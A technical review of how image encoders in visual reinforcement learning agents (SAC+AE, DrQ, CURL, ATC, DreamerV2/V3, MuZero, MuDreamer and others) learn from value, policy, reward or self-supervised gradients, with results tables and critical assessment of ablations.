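This problem does not arise with the PPO policy loss described earlier, because that loss treats the advantage as a constant and sends no gradient through the critic. When a PPO agent does badly with a shared encoder, the cause must be something else.

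### Whether the value loss is enough

Blocking the policy loss might seem to deprive the encoder of information about how to act. Yarats and colleagues argue that it does not, because SAC trains the policy towards a distribution that depends only on the critic:

$$\pi(a|o) \propto \exp\big(Q(o,a)/\alpha\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how random the policy is. If one action's estimated value exceeds another's by $\alpha$, the target policy takes it about 2.7 times as often. Features that let the critic value every action correctly therefore contain everything the policy needs.

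The argument depends on a critic that rates individual actions. PPO's critic estimates a single value for each state, which may contain no information about which action is better. The argument also concerns what information accurate values would require, so it does not guarantee that training with the value loss will produce good features from limited experience.

*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) provided a more direct test with DrQ, an agent built on SAC. DrQ kept SAC+AE's encoder design and its block on the policy loss but dropped the reconstruction loss, so only the value loss trained its convolutional layers.

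Without further changes, this did not work well. Kostrikov and colleagues tried five encoder designs with 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and all gave mediocre results in walker_walk. Across the three tasks they tested, scores tended to fall as encoders got larger, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

DrQ's remedy was to shift each stored image by up to four pixels in a random direction whenever the agent trained on it. The full version of DrQ also averages the value target over two shifted copies of the next image, and the value loss over two shifted copies of the current one. With shifted images, all five encoders performed similarly. The table compares DrQ with SAC+AE and with SAC trained on the true state.

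| Task | DrQ, 100,000 steps | SAC+AE, 100,000 | True state, 100,000 | DrQ, 500,000 steps | SAC+AE, 500,000 | True state, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| finger_spin | 901 | 747 | 672 | 938 | 914 | 927 |
| cartpole_swingup | 759 | 276 | 812 | 868 | 730 | 870 |
| reacher_easy | 601 | 225 | 919 | 942 | 601 | 975 |
| cheetah_run | 344 | 252 | 228 | 660 | 544 | 772 |
| walker_walk | 612 | 395 | 604 | 921 | 858 | 964 |
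| ball_in_cup_catch | 913 | 338 | 957 | 963 | 810 | 979 |
| Mean | 688 | 372 | 699 | 882 | 743 | 915 |

After 500,000 steps, DrQ came within about 4% of the mean score of SAC trained on the true state. This supports the claim that a critic's gradient can carry enough information about the task to train an image encoder. It also suggests that the reconstruction loss in SAC+AE may have helped partly by limiting overfitting, not only by teaching features that the value loss could not.

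DrQ's lead over SAC+AE is harder to interpret. The SAC+AE scores come from the original SAC+AE work, which used batches of 128 examples, while DrQ used 512. These comparisons also block the policy gradient throughout, so they do not show whether it would still be harmful with shifted images. Later work found that the value loss can itself destabilise an image encoder.

### What SAC+AE's features contain

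Yarats and colleagues also tested whether reconstruction made the robot's true state easier to predict from the features. They trained SAC+AE and plain image-based SAC on cheetah_run, froze both encoders, and fitted linear probes to predict the robot's 8 position and 9 velocity coordinates. In their plots, predictions from SAC+AE's features follow the true values closely, while those from plain SAC's features are much less accurate.

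Like the 2016 Atari test, the comparison lacks an untrained encoder. Plain SAC was also a much weaker agent on this task, so its encoder had trained on images from a worse policy, which may account for part of the difference.

Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that SAC+AE succeeded because coordinates could be read from its features. Yarats and colleagues replaced reconstruction with an auxiliary head that predicted the true state from the features, so the encoder was trained on the kind of quantities the probes had tested. This helped less than they expected, and in ball_in_cup_catch the agent did worse than plain SAC from images. The true state in this task has 8 numbers, whereas a stack of images has tens of thousands. They suggest that so few targets give too weak a signal to train a large convolutional encoder.

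They also tested whether the features were useful for other tasks. After training SAC+AE on walker_walk, they transferred its encoder to new agents for walker_stand and walker_run, which show the same robot but reward different behaviour. The new agents had no reconstruction loss, yet learned far better than agents that started with an untrained encoder.

The paper describes the transferred encoder as fixed but also says that the new agents backpropagate the critic's gradient, so it is unclear whether the encoder's weights stayed the same. The baseline was also easy to beat, since plain SAC had scored only 33 in walker_walk. The comparison didn't include an encoder that learned only by reconstructing images of the walking robot, so the result doesn't show how much of the transfer came from the value loss and how much from reconstruction.

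### Later agents

DrQ kept the policy loss from updating the encoder in a simpler agent with no auxiliary loss, and this convention was still in use in 2026. *PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) trains SAC agents with an auxiliary loss that gives similar features to images with similar rewards and similar likely successors. Its encoder is based on SAC+AE's, with convolutional weights shared between actor and critic, and is updated with the critic's loss and the auxiliary loss. SAC+AE updates the target encoder faster than the rest of the target critic, but *PAMD* moves both 0.5% of the way toward the current weights at each update.

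*MATE* (2026) applies a similar rule to SAC agents with memory. It cites Ni and colleagues' analysis and freezes the critic in the actor's loss. But it also states that only the value loss then updates the shared encoder, so the gradient path through the action must be blocked too. This matches the stricter block in SAC+AE and DrQ, although under the cited analysis the policy loss could keep training the encoder.

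Other recent designs share more of the network or block a different gradient. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, use one autoencoder for actor and critic, including the linear layer that SAC+AE kept separate. They update the whole autoencoder at every step, but do not specify whether the policy loss contributes. Louette and colleagues, in their PPO-like agent, block the value loss's gradient, rather than the policy loss's, before it reaches the encoder.

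*Echo* (2026) departs from the convention more clearly by training an image encoder with the gradient that SAC+AE blocks. Its critic learns from simulator states, so it can use large amounts of experience without rendered images. The visual policy is then trained with gradients that pass from the critic's value estimate through the chosen action into the actor and its image encoder. Only this step needs images, and a smaller set is enough. The critic does not take the encoder's features as input, so changing the encoder cannot inflate the critic's estimate for a given action. The policy loss therefore reaches the encoder only through the action, without the extra gradient that Ni and colleagues identified.

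## Training image encoders without policy or value gradients: CURL and ATC (2020)

SAC+AE kept the value gradient in its encoder after a version with no reward gradients did worse. But that version relied on a noisy autoencoder, so another self-supervised loss might still train an encoder alone. In 2020 researchers at Berkeley tested this with contrastive losses in two agents, CURL and ATC. CURL normally trains the encoder with the value loss as well, and blocked that gradient only in a side experiment. ATC's main design trains the encoder with the contrastive loss alone, and it matched end-to-end training in most of the tasks tested.

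### Contrastive learning and the InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise which observations belong together. Each observation in a batch supplies two views that should match, such as two random crops of one image. One is the anchor and the other is the positive. For each anchor, the positives of the other observations serve as negatives. The encoder turns each view into a short vector, or code, and the loss is low when the anchor's code matches its own positive's code much better than it matches the negatives' codes.

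Both agents use a loss called InfoNCE. For an anchor with code $q_i$ and positives with codes $k_j$, it is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(q_i^\top W k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q_i^\top W k_j)}$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. The fraction is the probability that a classifier would give to the correct match, so InfoNCE is an ordinary classification loss with one class for each observation in the batch.

Suppose a batch has three observations, A, B and C. The anchors' codes are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the positives' codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For simplicity, $W$ is the identity, so each score is a plain dot product, as in the version of ATC in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

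| Anchor | Score with A's positive | Score with B's positive | Score with C's positive | Probability of correct match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Random guessing would give a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, for each anchor. Anchor A's loss is lower, but its code matches C's positive just as well as its own. The gradient of the loss with respect to A's code is the probability-weighted average of the three positives minus the correct positive, or (−0.06, 0.53). A step of size 1 moves the code to (2.06, −0.53), away from C's positive, and raises the probability of the correct match to 0.60. In training, the same gradient propagates back to the encoder's weights.

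The negatives prevent the encoder from giving every observation the same code, because its matches would then be no better than guesses. But the loss contains no reward, and any feature that distinguishes the observations in a batch will reduce it. Once the matches are nearly certain, little gradient remains, even if the features omit something the policy needs. Similarly, the value loss in the earlier worked example had no error left to reduce.

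### CURL with a detached encoder

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) added a contrastive loss, InfoNCE, to a SAC agent. In its DeepMind Control tasks, each observation is a stack of three 100×100-pixel frames. The anchor and positive are two random 84×84 crops of the same stack, and each crop is taken from the same place in all three frames. The positives go through a momentum encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the main encoder's, and a stop-gradient keeps the loss from training it directly. The contrastive loss and the value loss both train the main encoder.

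After 500,000 steps, CURL averaged 846 over the six tasks that Yarats and colleagues had used, compared with 740 for SAC+AE and 902 for SAC trained on the true state. CURL scored lower than SAC+AE only on cheetah_run, by 518 to 550.

In an appendix experiment, Srinivas and colleagues blocked the value gradient before it reached the convolutional layers, but the value loss still trained the dense layers above them. With convolutional layers trained only by the contrastive loss, the agent reached near-optimal scores in most of the tasks tested. Cheetah was the main exception, with a clearly lower score than when the value gradient reached the whole encoder.

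It is unclear why cheetah was different. Srinivas and colleagues separately trained a network to predict the robot's true state from three-frame stacks. Its errors were larger in cheetah_run and walker_walk than in tasks where CURL learned as efficiently as SAC did from the true state. They suggest that images in the harder tasks may lack some information about the state. Missing information could explain why CURL trails an agent that receives the true state, but not why blocking a gradient worsened performance, because both versions of CURL learn from images.

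More specifically, the matching task may be too easy. Two crops of the same stack show the robot in the same pose, so an encoder can match them without representing speed, which determines the reward in cheetah_run. If so, the value loss would supply features that the contrastive loss trains only weakly. The ablation doesn't test this explanation.

### How ATC works

Stooke and colleagues, a group that included two of CURL's creators, made the matching task depend on time. In Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), the positive is an observation from slightly later in the same episode. The gap $k$ is one step in DeepMind Control and three steps in Atari and DeepMind Lab. For each pair in a batch, training proceeds as follows:

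1. Shift the anchor $o_t$ and the later observation $o_{t+k}$ at random, as DrQ does, and fill the gaps with copies of the edge pixels. In Atari, apply the shift to only one observation in ten.
2. Pass the anchor through the convolutional encoder and a linear layer, which compresses the result to a code $c_t$ of 128 or 256 numbers.
3. Use a small predictor network $h$ to move the code forward in time: $p_t = c_t + h(c_t)$.
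4. Pass the later observation through momentum copies of the encoder and linear layer to get its code, $\bar c_{t+k}$.
5. Score every anchor against every later observation in the batch as $p_t^\top W \bar c_{t+k}$, and apply InfoNCE.

The momentum weights follow the trained weights $\theta$ slowly:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.99\,\bar\theta + 0.01\,\theta$$

ATC does not need rewards or actions. Early attempts to add actions, either as an input to the predictor or as a prediction target, did not improve results much. The agent shares only ATC's convolutional encoder, not its linear layer, predictor or $W$.

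In online training, the agent collects experience using the current encoder and stores the observations. The reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the policy and value networks, with a stop-gradient that keeps their gradients from reaching the convolutional encoder. ATC updates the encoder on a batch of stored observations, the momentum copy moves 1% of the way towards the updated encoder, and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues used SAC with randomly shifted images in DeepMind Control, and PPO in Atari and DeepMind Lab, so their results cover both main ways of computing a policy loss.

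### Online results

The table compares the detached encoder with end-to-end training by the same algorithm.

| Tasks | Runs per agent | Result with the detached ATC encoder |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, six tasks | 10 | Equal or better in all six |
| DeepMind Lab, finding a goal in a maze | 5 | Slightly worse at first, better after a change in sampling |
| DeepMind Lab, laser tag | 5 | Better, with a further gain from twice as many encoder updates |
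| Atari, eight games | 8 | About equal in five, with the largest losses in Breakout and Space Invaders |

ATC helped most when rewards were rare. In a version of the cartpole task that gives reward only once the pole is upright, the detached agent learned much faster than the end-to-end agent. In laser tag, an agent that acts at random often sees its opponents but hardly ever tags one. The end-to-end agent's average score stayed at zero, but the detached agent's encoder could learn what opponents look like before the agent had tagged any.

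Stooke and colleagues also trained encoders with ATC and the policy and value losses together. In DeepMind Lab, this combination did only slightly better than the adjusted detached encoder. It helped more in Atari, improving performance in Breakout and Space Invaders, where the detached encoder had struggled.

Performance also improved in several Atari games, including Space Invaders, when ATC only set the encoder's starting weights. The researchers trained the encoder on 100,000 transitions from a random policy, then switched to end-to-end training. Shelhamer and colleagues had pretrained on the same amount of random play in 2016 and also found faster learning on average. ATC clearly helped in six of the eight games, either as an added loss or by setting the starting weights.

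### Frozen encoders

Stooke and colleagues also trained encoders on recorded play, froze them, and then trained new agents on top of them, so that the agents would not have to learn from an encoder that was still changing.

In four DeepMind Control tasks, ATC matched or beat both a contrastive loss like CURL's and an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the next observation. Of the three, only ATC matched or beat end-to-end training in every task. In DeepMind Lab, the researchers compared ATC with pixel control, from the UNREAL agent, and with contrastive predictive coding, which applies a contrastive loss across several time steps with a recurrent network. All three did about equally well in the maze, but ATC did clearly better in laser tag.

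In Atari, ATC was the only self-supervised loss to match end-to-end training in Gravitar and Breakout, and it was the best of the self-supervised losses tested in Space Invaders. The Breakout result is surprising because ATC had done badly in that game when used to train a detached encoder online. The loss can evidently produce features good enough to play Breakout well.

Two differences could explain the change. The frozen encoder stayed fixed while the policy learned, and it had trained on images of better play. Its Breakout images came from an agent that scored 279 points, whereas the online encoder started with images from a policy that could hardly hit the ball. If the better images caused the change, then reward still mattered in Breakout, because it had trained the policy that collected them. Separating the two explanations would need an online agent whose encoder learns from the recorded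 games.

### Encoders for several tasks

ATC's loss does not depend on a task, so one encoder can learn from recordings of several environments. Stooke and colleagues trained an encoder on four DeepMind Control environments, with only 20,000 updates, and then froze it. New agents using this encoder learned four other tasks as well as or better than end-to-end agents did. Three of those tasks involved robots that the encoder had never seen. The encoder helped most in pendulum_swingup and the cartpole task with rare rewards.

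Atari features transferred much less well. A single encoder trained on eight games did worse in three of them than encoders trained on each game alone. Doubling the number of filters in each layer recovered some of the lost performance, which suggests that the network had too little capacity for all eight games.

In a harder test, the encoder was trained on seven games and used in the eighth. Scores fell in most games but stayed well above those of agents with a frozen random encoder. The 2016 Atari test had lacked this comparison with an untrained encoder, which shows that some of what the encoder learned from other games was useful. The robots in DeepMind Control share a visual style and similar physics, while Atari games have little in common on screen. Removing reward from the loss therefore doesn't make features general if the training images lack variety.

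### How reward still affects a detached encoder

ATC's stop-gradient shields only the convolutional layers from policy and value gradients. In DeepMind Control, these layers turn each observation into a 7×7 map with 32 channels, or 1,568 numbers. The next layer, which learns from reward, compresses the map to 50 numbers. The listed settings imply that this layer has 78,400 weights, compared with about 30,000 in all four convolutional layers combined. The convolutional layers have to keep useful information, but training on reward determines which 50 combinations of it the agent uses. In DeepMind Lab, the policy and value losses also train a recurrent memory above the encoder.

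An experiment with frozen encoders indicates how much these upper layers matter. DeepMind Control agents still did best when the images were randomly shifted during policy training, even though the encoder could no longer overfit. Stooke and colleagues concluded that the shifts also regularise the policy, including its compression layer. (Later experiments tested whether image augmentation explains gains that researchers had credited to self-supervised losses.)

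The policy also still affects ATC's encoder through data collection, because it learns from reward and fills the buffer of recent observations that the encoder trains on. The effect is weaker in laser tag, where even a random agent sees opponents. In the maze task, the agent rarely sees the goal object early in training, so the encoder has few chances to learn its appearance.

Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by sampling some observations more often than others. Each observation's probability was

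$$p \propto 1 + R_{\text{abs}}, \qquad R_{\text{abs}} = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t |r_t|$$

where the sum covers the rewards that followed the observation and $\gamma$ discounts later ones. The maze gives 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing else. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an observation 50 steps before the goal has a weight of about 7, if no other goal follows, while one that leads to no reward has a weight of 1. With equal sampling, the detached encoder did slightly worse than end-to-end training. With weighted sampling it did better. Reward information thus made the difference in this task, although no reward gradient entered the convolutional layers.

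ATC needed twice the usual rate of encoder updates on two tasks, laser tag and cheetah_run. In laser tag, the contrastive batches were half the size of the PPO batches, so the encoder still trained on no more data than PPO did. CURL's detached encoder had failed on cheetah_run, and ATC's success there could come from matching across time or from the extra updates. The published comparison does not separate the two.

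### Attention maps in Breakout

To see what the features responded to, Stooke and colleagues averaged the absolute activations across the encoder's channels at each location and normalised the averages to make a map. They compared four encoders on one scene from Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

| Encoder | Strongest response |
|---|---|
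| Random weights | Mostly the bricks |
| ATC without random shifts, which led to poor play | The paddle |
| Full ATC, with random shifts and batches made of sequences | Near the ball |
| End-to-end training | Near the ball |

The paddle map illustrates how InfoNCE can go wrong. If a batch contains scenes from many moments, the paddle's position may be enough to identify the right match, so the encoder can achieve a low loss with little information about the ball. Batches made of short sequences are harder because the negatives include frames from just before and after the correct one. Using these batches helped in Breakout but had no effect in the other Atari games tested.

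It also explains why a low contrastive loss doesn't reliably predict the agent's score. Most of the encoders trained on recorded play picked the correct match from among hundreds of negatives more than 90% of the time. Random shifts often lowered this accuracy but improved the agent's performance. Across environments, Stooke and colleagues found no strong correlation between an encoder's final accuracy and how well its agent performed relative to one trained end to end.

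Their evidence on distracting features is less consistent. In the main text, they say that ATC encoders respond only to key objects, while reward-trained encoders also respond to potential distractions such as the game score. But in the caption to a laser-tag map in the appendix, they attribute the response to the score to an encoder trained with pixel control, and say the reward-trained encoder focuses on a coin, much as ATC's does. These examples therefore don't establish that reward gradients make an encoder respond to the score. Even the Breakout comparison covers only one scene.

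### Decoupled visual reinforcement learning in 2026

By 2026 "decoupling" had several meanings, and in some of them reward gradients still train the encoder. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, split an image's features into task-relevant and task-irrelevant parts, but SAC's losses still update their encoder together with the self-supervised losses. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient*, train the whole visual policy end-to-end. Their policy gradient leaves out the effect of earlier actions on later images, which avoids differentiating through the renderer.

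Work closer to ATC's idea often starts from a large encoder that others have trained on natural images. *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train a policy for a simulated robot arm on features from DINOv3, a frozen vision transformer. The policy loss trains an attention layer that compresses DINOv3's output (196 image patches with 384 numbers each) and a small transformer that chooses the actions. A stop-gradient keeps this loss from reaching DINOv3. The critic takes the simulator's true state as input, so the value loss does not affect the visual features.

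A major reason to freeze the encoder is to save computation, since backpropagation takes up most of the training time when the encoder is trainable. Freezing it also lets Marangola and colleagues compute each image's features once and reuse them for all of PPO's passes over a batch. ATC had offered a similar saving, since an agent with a frozen encoder can store compact feature maps instead of images.

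The choice of pretrained encoder strongly affected how often the arm could insert a peg into a hole. The best of seven frozen encoders, a small DINOv3 model, succeeded in 82.2% of simulated attempts and 66.7% of attempts on a real robot. Two larger encoders reached about 73% in simulation but only 3.3% and 10.0% on the real robot. Marangola and colleagues compare success with frozen and trainable encoders only for policies that learn by imitating a teacher, where freezing gave better results on the real robot. They do not report this comparison for reinforcement learning, so we don't know how blocking PPO's gradient affects success.

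A frozen encoder's features can also depend on reward from earlier training. *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first trains an encoder with SAC on a simpler task with its own reward, then freezes it to save memory during PPO. The link to reward is less direct in *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which robots handle wires and cables. Its visual encoder first learns by imitating a policy that was given the true state. PPO then trains the action output and critic while the encoder's backbone and attention layer stay fixed.

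Frozen general-purpose features can also fall short. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) trains policies by imitation, without the policy or value losses of reinforcement learning. Freezing the policies' DINOv2 encoder, a predecessor of DINOv3, cut average success on a set of simulated manipulation tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%. A randomly initialised encoder trained end-to-end reached 78.1%. Probes for detail relevant to the robot's actions gave an $R^2$ of 0.24 on the frozen features and 0.81 after training on the task. ATC's frozen encoders had the advantage of learning from images of the agents' own environments or similar ones.

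## Stopping image or reward gradients in a world model: the Dreamer ablations (2020–2026)

To detach an encoder, CURL and ATC had to block policy and value gradients. Dreamer agents keep these gradients out of the encoder by design. A Dreamer agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions, and trains its actor and critic on sequences the model generates. In DreamerV2, the 2020 version, the only reward gradient that reaches the encoder comes from reward prediction. One DreamerV2 experiment blocked that gradient, and another blocked the gradient from image reconstruction.

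### How a Dreamer agent learns

DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent plays and stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on stored sequences of 50 steps. At each step, a recurrent network summarises the past in a memory $h_t$. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the new image $x_t$ to produce features $z_t$.
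3. Three heads use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. A dynamics predictor guesses $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, without the image.
4. The agent holds the world model fixed and imagines what could follow from the stored situations. For 15 steps, the actor chooses actions, the dynamics predictor supplies the next features, and the reward head supplies the rewards.
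5. The critic and actor train on these imagined sequences, and the improved actor then collects new experience.

The world model's loss at each step is

$$L = -\ln p(x_t|h_t,z_t) - \ln p(r_t|h_t,z_t) - \ln p(\gamma_t|h_t,z_t) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big]$$

The first three terms are the errors in predicting the image, the reward $r_t$ and the continuation signal $\gamma_t$. The encoder outputs a distribution $q$ from which the features are sampled, and the dynamics predictor outputs a prediction $p$ of that distribution. The last term, the KL loss, measures the gap between $p$ and $q$. Minimizing it mainly moves $p$ towards $q$, but also moves $q$ towards $p$.

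All four terms train the encoder. The KL loss would be useless alone, because an encoder that ignored the image could reduce it to zero.

The policy and value losses apply only to imagined sequences, with the world model fixed, so they never update the encoder. In continuous-control tasks, the policy gradient passes back through the dynamics model to reach the actor but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

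### The DreamerV2 ablation

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV2 for 200 million frames in each of 55 Atari games. They repeated the training with either the image gradient or the reward gradient blocked before it reached $h_t$ and $z_t$. The reward head still learned in both cases, since the actor and critic need its predictions.

The table compares each version with the full agent. A tie means the scores were within 5% of each other. The median and mean scores are on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional gamer. The last column is the average share of the human world record, capped at 1 in each game.

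| Blocked gradient | Games better | Games worse | Games tied | Median score | Mean score | Share of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| Reward prediction | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| Image reconstruction | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Without image gradients, the agent played barely better than at random in the typical game. The counts of better and worse games don't show this, because a 6% drop and a complete failure each count as one worse game. The counts also make the loss of reward gradients look more harmful than it was. Without them, the median and the share of the record hardly changed, and if each untied game were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur about a third of the time.

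The mean score fell by almost half when the reward gradient was blocked, which seems to contradict this. But Hafner and colleagues warn that a few games in which the professional gamer did badly, such as James Bond and Video Pinball, dominate the mean. Removing layer normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, also cut the mean, to 5.95, while leaving the median at 1.66. The full agent's mean of 11.33 may even be a copying error, since the paper gives the same mean for a later version of the agent whose other scores all differ.

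Blocking the reward gradient improved performance on some games, so Hafner and colleagues suggest that features not trained to predict past rewards may generalise better to new situations. The evidence for this is weak, because performance got worse on more games than it improved on. Their other conclusion, that DreamerV2 can learn good features from images without reward gradients, has much better support.

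That conclusion applies only to reward prediction. No version in the table let the policy or value loss update the encoder, so the experiment can't show whether those gradients would have helped. Reward also still affected data collection when its gradient was blocked.

The size of the reward loss also matters. DreamerV2 reconstructs 64×64 greyscale images, so its image loss sums 4,096 squared errors at each step, while its reward loss has only one. Stopping the reward gradient may therefore have little effect, even if reward could teach the encoder something useful. *HarmonyDream* argues that image modelling typically dominates the training of such world models, and reports that keeping the image and reward losses in balance during training makes learning more efficient.

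### DreamerV3 and the value gradient

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on DreamerV3, which uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks. On 14 varied tasks, they blocked either the reconstruction gradient or the gradients from both reward and value prediction. They present the comparison as learning curves and conclude that performance depends mostly on reconstruction. *Nature* later published the paper as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025).

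DreamerV3 originally kept the gradients of its world model, actor and critic separate. The revised version also trains the critic on stored sequences, and the value gradients in the ablation probably reach the encoder through this extra loss.

The DreamerV3 test therefore covers more of the ways reward could shape the encoder than the DreamerV2 test did. But because it blocks the reward and value gradients together, it can't separate their effects. If one helped and the other interfered, the two effects could offset each other. Neither test let the policy loss train the encoder.

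### MuZero: a world model trained on reward

MuZero, a planning agent from 2019, shows that a world model can work without reconstruction. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) describes how MuZero's model starts from the encoder's features and predicts the reward, value and policy at each of several steps ahead. A tree search uses the model to examine possible action sequences, and the actions it explores most become the policy's training target. The model's parts train jointly on these predictions, so the reward, value and policy losses all shape its features.

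This makes MuZero quite different from DreamerV2 without image gradients. That version of DreamerV2 received gradients from reward prediction, but none from the value or policy loss. Its failure shows that these remaining losses were not enough, but not that reward gradients in general are too weak to train a world model.

The table gives scores in five Atari games after 200 million frames. DreamerV3 beat MuZero overall, but the results for individual games varied widely. The table includes PPO because its encoder also learns from policy and value losses without reconstruction.

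| Game | PPO | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,973 | 201,154 | 37,073 |
| Breakout | 299 | 799 | 384 |
| Chopper Command | 12,667 | 8,945 | 802,698 |
| Freeway | 33 | 0 | 34 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,368 | 0 | 1,852 |

In Breakout and Beam Rider, an agent whose encoder was trained on reward, value and policy played much better than one whose encoder was trained mainly on reconstruction. MuZero scored zero in Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Its lack of image reconstruction may have contributed, but it can't fully explain these failures, because PPO also lacks reconstruction and did well in Freeway and beat DreamerV3 in Montezuma's Revenge. Differences in exploration are another possible cause.

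Differences in compute and data also complicate the comparison. Hafner and colleagues estimate that training MuZero on one Atari game takes 80 accelerator-days, compared with 10 for DreamerV2, and the original MuZero Atari agent used 20 billion frames, compared with 200 million for DreamerV2. MuZero's successor, EfficientZero, added a self-supervised loss and learned from much less experience. That fits the idea that reward gradients need more data, but EfficientZero also differed from MuZero in other ways.

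### The cost of reconstructing every pixel

The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, whether or not it matters to the task. In Video Pinball, one of DreamerV2's weak games, the ball occupies a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the loss therefore did little to make the encoder represent the ball.

Moving backgrounds cause the opposite problem, because large irrelevant areas account for much of the loss. Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021) tested this in *DreamerPro* by putting videos of driving cars behind the robots in six DeepMind Control tasks. Their version of Dreamer averaged 62 out of 1,000, even though they had raised the weight of its reward loss to 1,000. It averaged 774 on plain backgrounds, with a harder version of one task.

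DreamerPro replaces reconstruction with a kind of clustering. It compares each image's code with 2,500 learned reference vectors (prototypes) and assigns the image to those that match best. One loss trains the encoder to predict this assignment from a randomly shifted copy of the image. Another trains the world model to predict it from the memory and features. The assignment procedure spreads each batch of images across the prototypes, which keeps the encoder from giving every image the same code.

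DreamerPro averaged scores of 857 on plain backgrounds and 562 on video backgrounds, so its encoder could learn without pixel targets even when there were no distractions to filter out. Each result comes from three runs, and the gains were uneven. In finger_spin on a plain background, two runs were nearly perfect and the third reached only about half the maximum score.

Removing either of the two new losses made the agent perform worse. Deng and colleagues did not remove both, because the original Dreamer paper had already shown that this fails. Reward prediction still trained the encoder in all their versions, and its contribution is especially hard to rule out in the video tasks, where its weight was 1,000.

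### MuDreamer: predicting values and actions

MuDreamer uses targets closer to MuZero's. It starts from DreamerV3 but blocks the reconstruction gradient, so the optional decoder is used only to show what the features contain. Its world model still predicts rewards and episode ends, and it adds a head that predicts the value and another that uses the features before and after each action to predict which action the agent took.

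The value head has no direct role in training the actor, which learns from a separate critic. Removing the value head is therefore an unusually clean test of whether value gradients improve a world model's features. Burchi and Timofte ran this test on 20 DeepMind Control tasks and also tried removing the action head.

| Version of MuDreamer | Mean score | Median score | Tasks equal to or better than full version |
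|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 784.7 | 849.6 | |
| No value prediction | 628.8 | 745.6 | 5 of 20 |
| No action prediction | 648.0 | 810.8 | 6 of 20 |
| Neither | 505.4 | 493.2 | 4 of 20 |
| No batch normalisation | 689.5 | 820.7 | 8 of 20 |

Value prediction clearly helped, since removing it lowered the mean by 156 points. Removing action prediction lowered it by 137, and removing both lowered it by 279. That is nearly the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that the encoder learned mostly different things from the two heads.

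The version with neither head, which learned its features only from reward prediction, episode-end prediction and the KL losses, averaged 505, about the same as the CURL agent in Burchi and Timofte's comparison. DreamerV2 had failed almost completely in Atari with a similar set of losses. The difference probably arises because many control tasks give reward at nearly every step, and that reward depends closely on the robot's pose or speed, while most steps in many Atari games give no reward.

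Differences between the agents may also have contributed. MuDreamer uses batch normalisation, which rescales features across a batch and helps prevent the encoder from giving every image the same features. Without batch normalisation, MuDreamer failed on some tasks because its encoder did this. Burchi and Timofte also adjusted the weights of the KL losses to suit an agent without reconstruction. DreamerV2 had no such changes when its image gradient was blocked.

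Full MuDreamer did slightly better than DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds, with a mean of 785 against 740, and much better on video backgrounds, with 517 against 84. Random actions scored 48 in the video tasks. In the cartpole task with rare rewards, MuDreamer scored 582 against DreamerV3's 793 on plain backgrounds, and zero on video backgrounds.

The optional decoder easily reconstructed images with plain backgrounds from these features, although no reconstruction gradient had reached the encoder. With video backgrounds, it recovered the robot's body against a blurred or single-coloured background. In the examples shown, DreamerV3 instead reproduced background details and lost the body. Features learned from reward, value and action can therefore retain much of a simple image and omit irrelevant parts of a busier one.

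### Dreamer-CDP: predicting the next features

MuDreamer's targets worked less well in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game with rare rewards, modelled on Minecraft. The Crafter score gives extra weight to new achievements, so raising the success rate of one achievement from 0% to 1% of episodes increases the score more than raising another from 90% to 100%.

Hauri and Zenke (2026) designed *Dreamer-CDP* to match DreamerV3 in this game without reconstruction. Their encoder first turns each image into an embedding $u_t$, a vector that does not depend on the agent's memory. A predictor then uses the memory to estimate the next image's embedding, with the loss

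$$L_{\text{CDP}} = -\cos\big(\mathrm{sg}(u_{t+1}),\ \hat u_{t+1}\big)$$

where $\hat u_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient. The loss is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The stop-gradient keeps the loss from changing the target directly to make it easier to predict. To guard further against collapse, Hauri and Zenke train the predictor faster than the encoder.

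| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
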